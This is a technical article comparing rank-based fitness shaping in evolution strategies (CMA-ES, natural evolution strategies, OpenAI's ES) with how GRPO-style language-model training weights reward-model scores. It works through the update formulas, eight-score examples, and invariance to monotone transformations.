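# Rank-based fitness shaping in evolution strategies and the case for ranking reward-model scores

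## Evolution strategies and reward-model training as weighted updates

An evolution strategy optimises a list of numbers by trial and error. It draws a batch of candidate lists at random, scores each one, and shifts the region it draws from toward the candidates that scored well. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced the family in the 1960s and 1970s. Evolution strategies suit problems in fields such as aeronautic design and control, where a simulator returns a score for a design but no formula for improving it. A candidate's score is called its fitness. Higher fitness is always better here, although some of the works below minimise it instead.

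Most evolution strategies in use today sort the candidates by fitness and give each one a fixed weight according to its rank, so the best candidate gets the same weight whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin. Since 2025, several methods for training language models have done the same with the scores of a reward model, a separate network that grades the language model's responses. Whether the reasons for ranking in evolution strategies also apply to reward-model scores depends on how similar the two procedures are. They share much of their mathematics, and most of their differences lie outside the update formula.

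### One generation of an evolution strategy

The best-known member of the family is CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the loop that it shares with its relatives. The algorithm keeps a search distribution, which in CMA-ES is a multivariate normal distribution with mean $m$, covariance matrix $C$ and step size $\sigma$. In each generation it draws $\lambda$ candidates,

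$$x_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C),$$

evaluates the fitness of each, and uses the results to choose the next $m$, $C$ and $\sigma$. The fitness values are all that the algorithm learns about the problem, and the number of evaluations is the cost of the search. With its learning rate at the usual value of 1, the mean moves by

$$m \leftarrow m + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - m),$$

where the weight $w_i$ depends only on the rank of candidate $i$.

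A stripped-down version made the method popular for neural networks. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, took the parameters $\theta$ of a network that controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari game, and added Gaussian noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to them in $n$ separate copies. Each copy ran through an episode and earned a total reward $F_i$. The update was

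$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

with a learning rate $\alpha$ and a $\sigma$ that stayed the same throughout. On 1,440 parallel workers this taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. In practice the team put ranks in place of the raw $F_i$.

### The log-derivative identity

It is not obvious that adding up random noise vectors, each multiplied by a score, should improve anything. The justification is a short piece of calculus, which Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, give as follows. Let $p_\theta(z)$ be the probability density from which the algorithm draws a sample $z$, and let $f(z)$ be its score. The expected score is

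$$J(\theta) = \int f(z)\,p_\theta(z)\,dz.$$

Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \nabla_\theta p_\theta / p_\theta$, and hence $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Substituting,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\;p_\theta(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

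An average over $\lambda$ samples estimates the right-hand side:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} f(z_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_k).$$

The estimate does not use the derivative of $f$, so the method works on a black box. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_k)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make $z_k$ more likely, and the score sets how much weight that direction gets. For a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, this vector equals $(z_k-\theta)/\sigma^2$, or $\epsilon_k/\sigma$. Substituting it into the estimate gives exactly the update of Salimans and colleagues.

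With $f = 1$, the identity gives $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)] = 0$, because the integral of a density is always 1 and its gradient is therefore 0. Subtracting a constant from every score thus changes the noise in the update but not its expected value, so the multiplier on each gradient does not have to be the raw score, even when the goal is to raise the expected raw score.

CMA-ES fits the same pattern with one addition. In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) multiply the weighted sum by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly a small change in each parameter alters the distribution. Applied to normal distributions, their scheme yields a version of CMA-ES. For the mean, the gradient of the log-density is the inverse covariance times $(x_i - m)$, and the inverse Fisher matrix is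 the covariance. The covariance and its inverse cancel, leaving the difference $x_i - m$ in Hansen's formula.

### One step of training against a reward model

A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ to every response $o$ to a prompt $q$. It generates the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To train the model toward responses that people prefer, developers first need a way to score responses.

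That is the job of the reward model. People, or another AI model, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a network $r_\phi$ to these choices, usually with a loss based on the model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log s\big(r_\phi(q,o^{+}) - r_\phi(q,o^{-})\big)\big], \qquad s(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

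Here $o^{+}$ is the preferred response and $o^{-}$ the rejected one. The logistic function $s$ converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores.

Once the reward model is in place, training proceeds in steps. In the experiments with *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), one of the methods that rank rewards, each step samples 8 responses to each of 128 prompts from the current model. The reward model scores all 1,024 responses, and the update raises the probability of the better responses to each prompt and lowers that of the worse ones.

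Their point of comparison is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains an additional network, typically about as large as the language model, to predict the reward and serve as a baseline. GRPO does without that network and compares the $G$ responses to one prompt with each other. The advantage of response $i$, the weight that the update puts on it, is its standardised reward:

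$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The standard deviation here divides by $G$. Dividing by $G-1$, another common convention, shrinks every advantage by the same proportion, about 6% in a group of eight. *OR Else* (2026) includes a small positive constant that keeps the denominator away from zero when the scores are nearly equal.

The full GRPO objective contains two safeguards. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which writes it with the probabilities of whole responses, the quantity to maximise for one prompt is

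$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-c, 1+c)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

The model $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the one that generated the responses. The clipping removes any gain from pushing the ratio $\rho_i$ beyond a narrow band around 1. At the first gradient step after sampling the two models are identical, every ratio equals 1 and the clipping has no effect. The gradient of $\rho_i$ is then $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$, and the gradient of the whole objective is

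$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

*DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling, so in that case the first step was the only step.

The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the trained model, and it grows as that model drifts away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is meant to stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes on responses far from the reward model's training data. Its strength varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$, while the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library gives a recipe with 0.001. The same library's *GRPO Trainer* sets $\beta$ to 0 by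 default because several studies did well without the penalty. Those studies trained on reasoning problems with checkable answers, where there is no learned scorer to exploit, so they provide little evidence about whether the penalty can be dropped when a reward model supplies the scores.

### The shared form

Leaving aside the Fisher matrix and the KL penalty, both procedures change $\theta$ in proportion to

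$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_i).$$

| | Evolution strategy | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Sample $z_i$ | a parameter vector | a response to a prompt |
| Distribution $p_\theta$ | the search distribution | the language model's output distribution for that prompt |
| What $\theta$ stands for | the mean of the search distribution, sometimes also its spread | the weights of the language model |
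| Score | fitness | reward-model score |

The scores affect the update only through the weights $w_i$. Choosing between raw scores, standardised scores and ranks therefore means choosing $w_i$, and an argument for one choice in an evolution strategy may also apply to training a language model.

*DeepSeekMath* arranges language-model training methods in the same way and calls the weight a "gradient coefficient". Supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples always has a coefficient of 1. Online rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, gives every correct answer the same coefficient and ignores wrong ones. GRPO uses the advantage as the coefficient. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better than online rejection sampling on two mathematics benchmarks, and *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to the graded coefficients. But GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely,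 so the comparison is weak evidence that the size of a reward matters beyond its sign or rank.

### Where the two settings differ

Salimans and colleagues compare the gradient estimates used in policy-gradient reinforcement learning and evolution strategies. Both methods add noise to smooth an objective that has no usable derivative. Policy-gradient methods add it to the actions, which for a language model are its token choices, while evolution strategies add it to the parameters. If the actions contribute uncorrelated terms, the variance of the policy-gradient estimate grows almost linearly with episode length, while the variance of the evolution-strategy estimate does not depend on length. The methods also rank different things, since a top-ranked parameter vector is a possible final answer, whereas a top-ranked response is a single sample from a model and is useful only for updating it.

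An evolution strategy can optimise the parameters of a language model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) perturbed all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 30 perturbed copies per generation. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so every difference in score came from the weights. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 10.0% to 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for the better of two GRPO configurations. Qiu and colleagues standardised the rewards and left out the rank transformation to keep the algorithm simple, so the choice between ranks and z-scores does not cleanly separate evolution strategies from reward-model training. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) mixes the two fields further by taking one response from each of several perturbed models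 and turning the rewards into group-relative advantages.

A second difference is the number of objectives. An evolution strategy gives each candidate one fitness value, so if the objective is an average over many tasks, it averages before comparing candidates. GRPO standardises rewards within each prompt first and averages over prompts afterwards. A prompt whose eight responses differ by hundredths of a point therefore produces advantages as large as one whose responses differ by whole points. Hugging Face warns that dividing by the group's standard deviation can bias training according to the question's difficulty, and offers the option of computing the standard deviation over the whole batch.

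Populations in evolution strategies are usually larger than groups in language-model training, though the ranges overlap. Qiu and colleagues report that earlier neural-network applications used 10,000 candidates or more. The default in CMA-ES is $4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$ for $n$ parameters, which gives 10 candidates for ten parameters and 24 for a thousand. Group sizes in language-model training range from 8 in the work of Choi and colleagues to 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, with 16 in the Hugging Face recipe. CMA-ES partly compensates for a small population by carrying information about good directions from one generation to the next. Small groups in GRPO lack this help. With a group of eight, GRPO estimates the mean and spread for a prompt from only those eight scores, and relies on the other prompts in the batch to even out the errors.

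The two methods also set the size of each move differently. CMA-ES adds up its recent moves and increases $\sigma$ when the sum is longer than chance would produce, which happens when the moves point the same way. It decreases $\sigma$ when they cancel. Because $\sigma$ scales the next move of the mean, moves can vary in length even when the weights are fixed. Salimans and colleagues, however, saw no benefit from adapting $\sigma$ and held it constant. A language model has no counterpart to $\sigma$, since the same parameters determine which responses it favours and how varied they are. Training typically uses a standard optimiser with a preset learning rate ($10^{-6}$ in both *DeepSeekMath* and the experiments of Choi and colleagues) and relies on clipping, and on the KL penalty if there is one, to limit the movement.

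Finally, a reward-model score is an estimate of what people would prefer, whereas the fitness in a typical optimisation problem is the quantity that the user wants to improve. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current methods trust the reward signal completely, although even PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical solution steps, contains about 20% wrong labels. Suppose that a reward model gives eight responses to one prompt these scores:

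$$9.0,\quad 2.1,\quad 2.0,\quad 1.8,\quad 1.5,\quad 1.1,\quad 0.9,\quad 0.6.$$

The top response scores 6.9 points above the second, while the other seven are within 1.5 points of each other. It may be far better than the rest, or it may contain a phrase that the reward model overrates. The scores are the same in both cases, and the choice of weights determines how much the 6.9-point lead affects the update.

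## How raw fitness was replaced by ranks and utility weights

Much of the written case for ranking comes from work on genetic algorithms, a family of optimisers related to evolution strategies. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, often strings of bits. It selects some as parents, then mixes and mutates copies of them to make the next population. In the classic form, which grew out of John Holland's work in the 1970s, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Researchers introduced ranking in the 1980s to fix two faults of that rule.

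### Fitness-proportional selection and its two faults

On each draw, candidate $i$ becomes a parent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{\lambda} f_j},$$

as Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, write the rule for a population in which every candidate is different. No fitness value may be negative. Over $\lambda$ draws, the expected number of copies of a candidate is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness.

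If the eight scores from the end of the previous section (9.0, 2.1, 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6) are the fitness values of eight candidates, they add up to 19. The best candidate then has a 47% chance of being selected on each draw and fills 3.8 of the eight places on average, while the runner-up fills 0.9.

James Baker described the danger in the 1985 *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, where he called a candidate with such a large share a "super individual". Because the population size is constant, every extra copy of the super individual displaces another candidate, and within a generation or two its descendants may wipe out useful traits that other candidates had developed. The population becomes uniform before the search has found a good solution, a problem called premature convergence. Baker attributed this to the proportionality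 itself, while noting that Holland's theorems depend on it.

Baker's alternative was to base the number of offspring on a candidate's rank "and not on the magnitude" of its performance. The user chooses the expected number of copies for the best candidate, and the numbers for the others fall along a straight line. In the notation of Goldberg and Deb, the expected number is

$$a(x) = c - 2(c-1)\,x, \qquad 1 \le c \le 2,$$

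where $x$ runs from 0 for the best candidate to 1 for the worst. The slope keeps the average at one copy each. With $c = 2$ and eight candidates, the best gets 2 copies, the second 1.71, and the last none. The best candidate's 6.9-point lead earns it 0.29 of a copy more than the runner-up, exactly what a lead of 0.1 would earn.

Fitness-proportional selection can also be too weak. Adding 100 to each of the eight scores lowers the best candidate's chance on each draw to 13.3%, against 12.3% for the worst. Selection becomes almost random, although the differences between the candidates haven't changed. Something similar happens in an ordinary run. Whitley (1994) explains in *A Genetic Algorithm Tutorial* that the average fitness rises over the generations while the variance falls, until little separates the best candidate from the worst and selection pressure fades.

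### Whitley's case for ranks

Darrell Whitley of Colorado State University made the strongest claim for ranking in 1989, in a paper subtitled "Why Rank-Based Allocation of Reproductive Trials is Best". His algorithm, Genitor, produces one offspring at a time, chooses the parents by rank, and replaces the worst member of the population with the offspring. In the 1994 tutorial, Whitley explains that ranking helps to maintain "a more constant selective pressure". The distance between first and second place is the same in the last generation as in the first, however close the fitness values have become.

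Whitley also mentions a simpler repair, subtracting the worst fitness in the population from all the others. This restores the lost selection pressure but makes Baker's problem worse, whereas ranking deals with both. For the eight scores, subtraction raises the best candidate's chance on each draw from 47% to 59%.

The user can then set the strength of the pressure. The manual page *SelectLRSelective* (2025), for an R implementation of Whitley's rule, recommends a bias above 1 and preferably below 2, with a default of 1.5. The bias plays the same role as $c$ above, and at a value of 1 every candidate is equally likely to become a parent.

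Goldberg and Deb calculated how long the best candidate takes to fill all but one of the places in a population through selection alone, without mutation or recombination. For 256 candidates with fitness values spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give about 1,400 generations under fitness-proportional selection and between 10 and 11 under linear ranking with $c = 2$. Under ranking, the best candidate's share of the next generation depends only on its share of the current one, not on the other candidates' fitness values, which is why Goldberg and Deb credit ranking with an "even, controllable pressure".

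They also found that linear ranking has the same expected effect as a tournament between two candidates. If two candidates are drawn at random and the better one is copied, each candidate receives on average as many copies as it would under linear ranking with $c = 2$. If the better one wins only with probability $p$, the equivalent setting is $c = 2p$. A procedure that only compares pairs therefore already applies linear rank weights.

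Genitor's good results are weaker evidence for ranks than Whitley's subtitle suggests. Because Genitor always removes the worst member, the best candidate can multiply by up to $e^2$, about 7.4, in the time it takes to produce one population's worth of offspring, compared with at most 2 under ordinary linear ranking. Goldberg and Deb argued that this fast growth alone could explain Whitley's results and that other selection rules with equal growth should do as well, but they did not run that comparison.

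Thirty years later, Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021), in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, reversed Whitley's subtitle to "Why Inverse Rank-Based Allocation of Reproductive Trials is Best". They studied algorithms that, like Genitor, discard the worst member at each step. On a test function with two peaks at opposite ends of the search space, they proved that choosing parents uniformly at random almost always takes exponentially long to find both peaks. Always breeding from the worst member finds both efficiently, provided the population is large enough. Since that rule can get stuck on a poor local peak, they recommend drawing a few candidates and breeding from the least fit. They disagree with Whitley about the direction and strength of selection pressure, but their rule still uses only the order of the fitness values.

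### Weighted recombination in CMA-ES

Evolution strategies have relied on order from early on, because their classic rule keeps the $\mu$ best of $\lambda$ candidates and discards the rest. CMA-ES refines this by giving the survivors unequal weights. It does not draw parents by lot. It averages the survivors directly, so a weight does the work that the expected number of copies does in a genetic algorithm. Hansen defines the new mean of the search distribution as

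$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\,x_{i:\lambda},$$

where $x_{i:\lambda}$ is the $i$-th best of the $\lambda$ candidates. All $\mu$ weights are positive, and none is larger than the weight of a better-ranked candidate. They also sum to one, which makes this the same step as the update of $m$ in the previous section.

Hansen summarises a set of weights in one number, the variance effective selection mass:

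$$\mu_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i^2}.$$

If the fitness values are pure noise, the ranks are random and the new mean is a weighted average of independent points. When each point has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 = \sigma^2/\mu_{\text{eff}}$, the same as a plain average of $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ points. $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 if the best candidate has all the weight and $\mu$ if the weights are equal. Raising it averages out more noise, but the new mean follows the best candidates less closely. Hansen considers a value near $\lambda/4$ usually reasonable.

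One simple choice in the tutorial is to keep the better half and let the weights fall in equal steps. For eight candidates this gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 3.3$. The default weights in CMA-ES fall faster. They start from the logarithmic values

$$w'_i = \ln\frac{\lambda+1}{2} - \ln i,$$

which are positive for the better half of the population. Dividing each positive value by their sum gives, for $\lambda = 8$, weights of 0.530, 0.286, 0.143 and 0.041, with $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 2.6$. The worse half does not affect the mean. Current versions do give it negative weights when they update the covariance matrix, to reduce the spread in directions that produced poor candidates.

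The logarithmic weights have some theoretical support. In 2005, Dirk Arnold derived the rank weights that give the fastest progress on a simple bowl-shaped function in a very large number of dimensions. The weight for rank $i$ is proportional to the expected value of the $i$-th largest of $\lambda$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight draws, the four positive values are about 1.42, 0.85, 0.47 and 0.15. Scaled to sum to one, they become 0.49, 0.29, 0.16 and 0.05, close to the CMA-ES defaults. In Arnold's solution, the worse half has negative weights of the same sizes, which CMA-ES leaves out when it updates the mean.

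Fixing the weights in advance is also practical because it keeps $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ constant. CMA-ES uses $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ to set several other parameters, including those of cumulative step-size adaptation, its rule for changing $\sigma$. Weights proportional to raw fitness would change $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ in every generation.

### Utilities in natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies were derived from the gradient of expected fitness and had to have ranks added, whereas CMA-ES began as a set of selection rules and was only later interpreted as gradient ascent. In their first paper on natural evolution strategies, in 2008, Wierstra and colleagues found that the plain gradient shrank the search distribution too early. Suppose fitness drops steeply on one side of the current mean and rises slowly on the other. The very low scores on the steep side dominate the gradient estimate,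 and sampling less widely is the easiest way to avoid them. The estimated gradient can therefore push the spread toward zero while better solutions lie further up the gentle slope.

Their answer was fitness shaping, a transformation that rewards good samples more than it punishes bad ones. Any increasing function would do, and they treated the choice as a tuning parameter. Functions of the rank worked best in their tests, partly because they "circumvent the problem of extreme fitness values disproportionately distorting the gradient". The team added that ranks made it unnecessary to adjust the learning rate carefully during a run. In all the experiments of that paper, the shaped fitness was

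$$i + 5\lambda\, i^{20},$$

where $i$ is the relative rank, from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. The twentieth power makes this very steep. In the population of 50 that Wierstra and colleagues used on five-dimensional problems, the best candidate has about a third of the total and the top five have 87%. With only eight candidates, the best alone would have 89%. The algorithm also fits a baseline, which removes the common part of these values.

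By 2011 the steep power had given way to a milder formula and the main reason had changed. Wierstra and colleagues now introduced ranks to make the algorithm invariant "under monotonically increasing" transformations of the fitness. They replaced the fitness of the $k$-th best candidate with a utility,

$$u_k = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}+1) - \log k\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{\lambda} \max\!\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}+1) - \log j\big)} - \frac{1}{\lambda},$$

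and used these utilities in the weighted sum of log-density gradients. The first term closely resembles the CMA-ES weights, and the 2011 paper says that it chose the formula for ease of comparison with them. Subtracting $1/\lambda$ makes the utilities sum to zero and, like any constant shift, leaves the expected update alone.

With eight candidates, the logarithm of $\lambda/2+1$ is $\log 5$, so the fifth candidate already gets zero from the first term. The first four get 0.494, 0.281, 0.157 and 0.068. After the subtraction of 0.125, the utilities are

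$$0.369,\quad 0.156,\quad 0.032,\quad -0.057,\quad -0.125,\quad -0.125,\quad -0.125,\quad -0.125.$$

The fourth-best candidate is in the upper half of the population and still ends up with a negative weight.

These values do not quite meet Wierstra and colleagues' own requirement that the absolute utilities sum to 1, which is meant to keep the utilities from getting mixed up with the learning rate. The eight absolute values above sum to about 1.11. The sum varies with population size, from exactly 1 for four candidates to nearly 1.21 for very large populations. With a fixed population of eight, this only makes the effective learning rate 11% larger than its nominal value. When a comparison varies the population size, the changing scale of the weights could cause a small part of any difference.

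The exact curve may matter little. Wierstra and colleagues write that in their experience the choice "has not been crucial to performance", as long as the utilities are monotone and depend on ranks instead of raw fitness, and they give a linear function of rank as an example. Similarly, the 2008 paper's results were robust to changes in the constants of its much steeper formula. Both observations concern standard optimisation benchmarks, where the algorithm could measure fitness exactly.

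### Linear ranks in OpenAI's method

Salimans and colleagues took up fitness shaping in 2017 with the linear function. They wrote that a rank transformation of the returns "removes the influence of outlier individuals in each population" and makes it less likely that the search will fall into a local optimum early in training. The code that OpenAI released sorts the $n$ returns and computes

$$u_k = \frac{n-k}{n-1} - \frac{1}{2},$$

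so that the weights run in equal steps from $+0.5$ for the best candidate to $-0.5$ for the worst. For eight candidates they are 0.500, 0.357, 0.214, 0.071 and the same four values with a minus sign. The sorting gives tied candidates different ranks, in whatever order the sort leaves them.

The team evaluated perturbations in mirrored pairs, adding $\sigma\epsilon$ to the parameters of one copy of the network and subtracting it from those of another. Each pair contributes $(u_+ - u_-)\,\epsilon$ to the update, where $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the two copies' linear ranks among all the copies. A pair's contribution therefore grows with the gap between its ranks and is almost nothing when they are adjacent. Any constant in the weights, such as the $-\tfrac12$, cancels within each pair.

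### From ranks to quantiles

A rank is a fact about a batch. The same candidate may come first among one set of eight and third among another. This makes it awkward to say what a rank-based algorithm is optimising, because no candidate has a weight of its own. Ollivier and colleagues solved this in their work on information-geometric optimisation by replacing the rank with a quantile. With higher fitness taken as better, the quantile of a candidate $x$ is the probability that a fresh draw from the current search distribution beats it:

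$$q_\theta(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[f(x') > f(x)\big].$$

The best possible candidate has quantile 0 and a median one has 0.5. A selection scheme is a non-increasing function $w$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and the rewritten fitness is

$$W_\theta(x) = w\big(q_\theta(x)\big).$$

If ties have positive probability, $W_\theta(x)$ is the average of $w$ over the interval from the probability that a fresh draw scores strictly higher than $x$ to the probability that it scores at least as high. Candidates with the same score therefore get the same value, unlike in OpenAI's code.

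In practice the algorithm does not know the quantiles, so it estimates them from the batch. The $i$-th best of $\lambda$ candidates gets the estimate $(i-\tfrac12)/\lambda$, and its weight is

$$\hat w_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,w\!\left(\frac{i-\tfrac12}{\lambda}\right).$$

For eight candidates, the estimated quantiles are $1/16, 3/16, \dots, 15/16$.

Each set of rank weights above corresponds to a choice of $w$. The straight line $w(q) = \tfrac12 - q$ gives OpenAI's linear ranks, up to a constant factor. Setting $w(q) = 1$ up to $q = \tfrac14$ and 0 beyond it keeps the top quarter with equal weights. In large populations, the logarithmic utilities of natural evolution strategies correspond to $w(q) = -2\ln(2q) - 1$ for the better half and $w(q) = -1$ for the rest.

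Because the quantile refers to the current search distribution, $W_\theta$ changes whenever $\theta$ does, so the algorithm climbs an objective that moves with it.

### The eight scores under each rule

For comparison, the table includes the standardised rewards that GRPO would use as advantages. The eight scores have a mean of 2.375 and a standard deviation of 2.553.

| Rank | Score | Standardised reward | CMA-ES default | Natural evolution strategies | Linear ranks |
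|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 2.595 | 0.530 | 0.369 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2.1 | −0.108 | 0.286 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −0.147 | 0.143 | 0.032 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 1.8 | −0.225 | 0.041 | −0.057 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.343 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.071 |
| 6 | 1.1 | −0.499 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.214 |
| 7 | 0.9 | −0.578 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.357 |
| 8 | 0.6 | −0.695 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.500 |

The proportions within a column matter more than the raw sizes, because changing the learning rate could compensate for differences in overall scale between columns. In the three columns whose weights sum to zero, the top response has 50% of the total absolute weight under standardisation, 33% under the logarithmic utilities and 22% under linear ranks.

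Standardisation gives the second-best of the eight responses a negative weight, because the score of 9.0 pulls the mean above that response's score. An update with these weights would make the response less likely.

Ranking also distorts the scores. The second and third responses differ by 0.1 points, which could easily be reward-model error, but their logarithmic utilities differ by 0.124. The fifth and eighth differ by 0.9 points and receive identical utilities. Linear ranks distinguish the fifth from the eighth, but they treat the gap of 0.1 between second and third the same as the gap of 6.9 between first and second.

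### Standardising, clipping and keeping the top fraction

Standardising is one of three other common treatments of scores that are easy to confuse with rank weights. It removes the location and overall scale of the scores but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In the table, the gap between the top two responses is 69 times the gap between the second and third, in both raw scores and standardised rewards. If the top score had been 2.2 instead of 9.0, with the other seven unchanged, the second response's standardised reward would have been $+1.03$ instead of $-0.11$, while all the rank weights would have stayed the same.

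Clipping replaces every score beyond some limit with that limit. This shortens the 6.9-point lead and leaves gaps within the limit unchanged, but someone has to choose the limit in the units of the score. The order of operations also matters. Clipping the raw scores at 3 and then standardising gives the top response 1.91 and the second 0.66. Standardising first and then clipping at 2 gives the top response 2.00 but leaves the second at $-0.11$, because the outlier has already shifted the mean and inflated the standard deviation. The clipping in GRPO's objective is separate and does not change the scores.

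Keeping only the top fraction depends on order alone and is the crudest kind of rank weighting, with $w_i = 1/\mu$ for the best $\mu$ candidates and zero for the others. Keeping the top half of the eight responses gives a weight of 0.25 to both the response that scored 9.0 and the one that scored 1.8. All the selection happens at the cut-off, so if noise in the scores swaps the fourth and fifth responses, the one that drops out loses a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.04 under the CMA-ES defaults.

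## Invariance to monotone transformations of the score

Rank weights discard the size of the gaps between scores. In return, an optimiser that uses only the order behaves identically on any two fitness functions that rank the candidates the same way. In 2011, Wierstra and colleagues gave this invariance as their main reason for ranking. The argument has a proof, so its premises are easy to list and to test against reward-model training.

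### The theorem and its proof

Let $f$ be a fitness function and $g$ any strictly increasing function, such as a cube or an exponential. Auger and Hansen showed in *Linear Convergence of Comparison-Based Step-Size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) that if a rank-based optimiser runs once on $f$ and once on $g(f)$, from the same starting point and with the same random draws, the means and step sizes of the two runs match in every generation.

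The proof is by induction. Suppose that the two runs are in the same state at generation $t$. The same random draws then produce the same candidates. Because $g$ preserves every comparison, both runs sort these candidates in the same order, and ties remain ties. The update depends only on the state, the draws and the order, so both runs reach the same state at generation $t+1$. Since they started in the same state, they are in the same state at every generation.

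Standardised rewards lack this property. Taking the logarithm of the eight scores from the previous sections (9.0, 2.1, 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6) leaves every rank, and so every rank weight, unchanged. But it moves the second response's standardised reward from $-0.11$ to $+0.30$, so the update makes that response more likely instead of less likely.

### Contours without heights

A level set is the set of points with the same fitness, like a contour line on a map. Applying $g$ changes the heights of the contours but not their positions. Glasmachers explains in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) that the level sets and their order are therefore the only features of the fitness function that affect a rank-based optimiser.

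This makes it impossible to guarantee progress in units of fitness, since a suitable $g$ can turn any gain into an arbitrarily small or large one. Glasmachers measures progress by the volume of the set of points better than the current one. If fitness is minus the squared distance from the origin in two dimensions, this volume is $\pi\|x\|^2$, and it stays $\pi\|x\|^2$ under every $g$. For algorithms that always keep the best point found so far, he proves that one new candidate reduces the volume by at least

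$$\frac{p^2}{2u}$$

on average, where $p$ is the probability that the candidate is an improvement and $u$ is the highest density of the search distribution. The bound needs no assumption about slopes or smoothness. The quantile of Ollivier and colleagues, from the previous section, follows the same idea but weights the better points by their probability under the search distribution.

### What the invariance is good for

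Hansen calls invariance "a fundamental design criterion for any search algorithm", because it lets experimental results generalise. Someone who tests CMA-ES on $-\|x\|^2$ has also tested it on every increasing transformation of that function, including ones with jumps. But the results generalise this way only to functions with the same contours.

Auger and Hansen add two practical advantages. An error in measuring fitness affects the algorithm only if it changes the result of a comparison. The algorithm can also run without numerical fitness, for instance on a user's stated preferences between candidates.

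The invariance also helped to prove how fast evolution strategies converge. Convergence is linear if the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per generation in the long run, and no comparison-based method can converge faster than linearly. The proofs concern scaling-invariant functions, for which scaling all distances from the optimum $x^*$ by the same factor leaves every comparison unchanged. If $x^*+y$ is fitter than $x^*+z$, then $x^*+cy$ is fitter than $x^*+cz$ for every positive number $c$.

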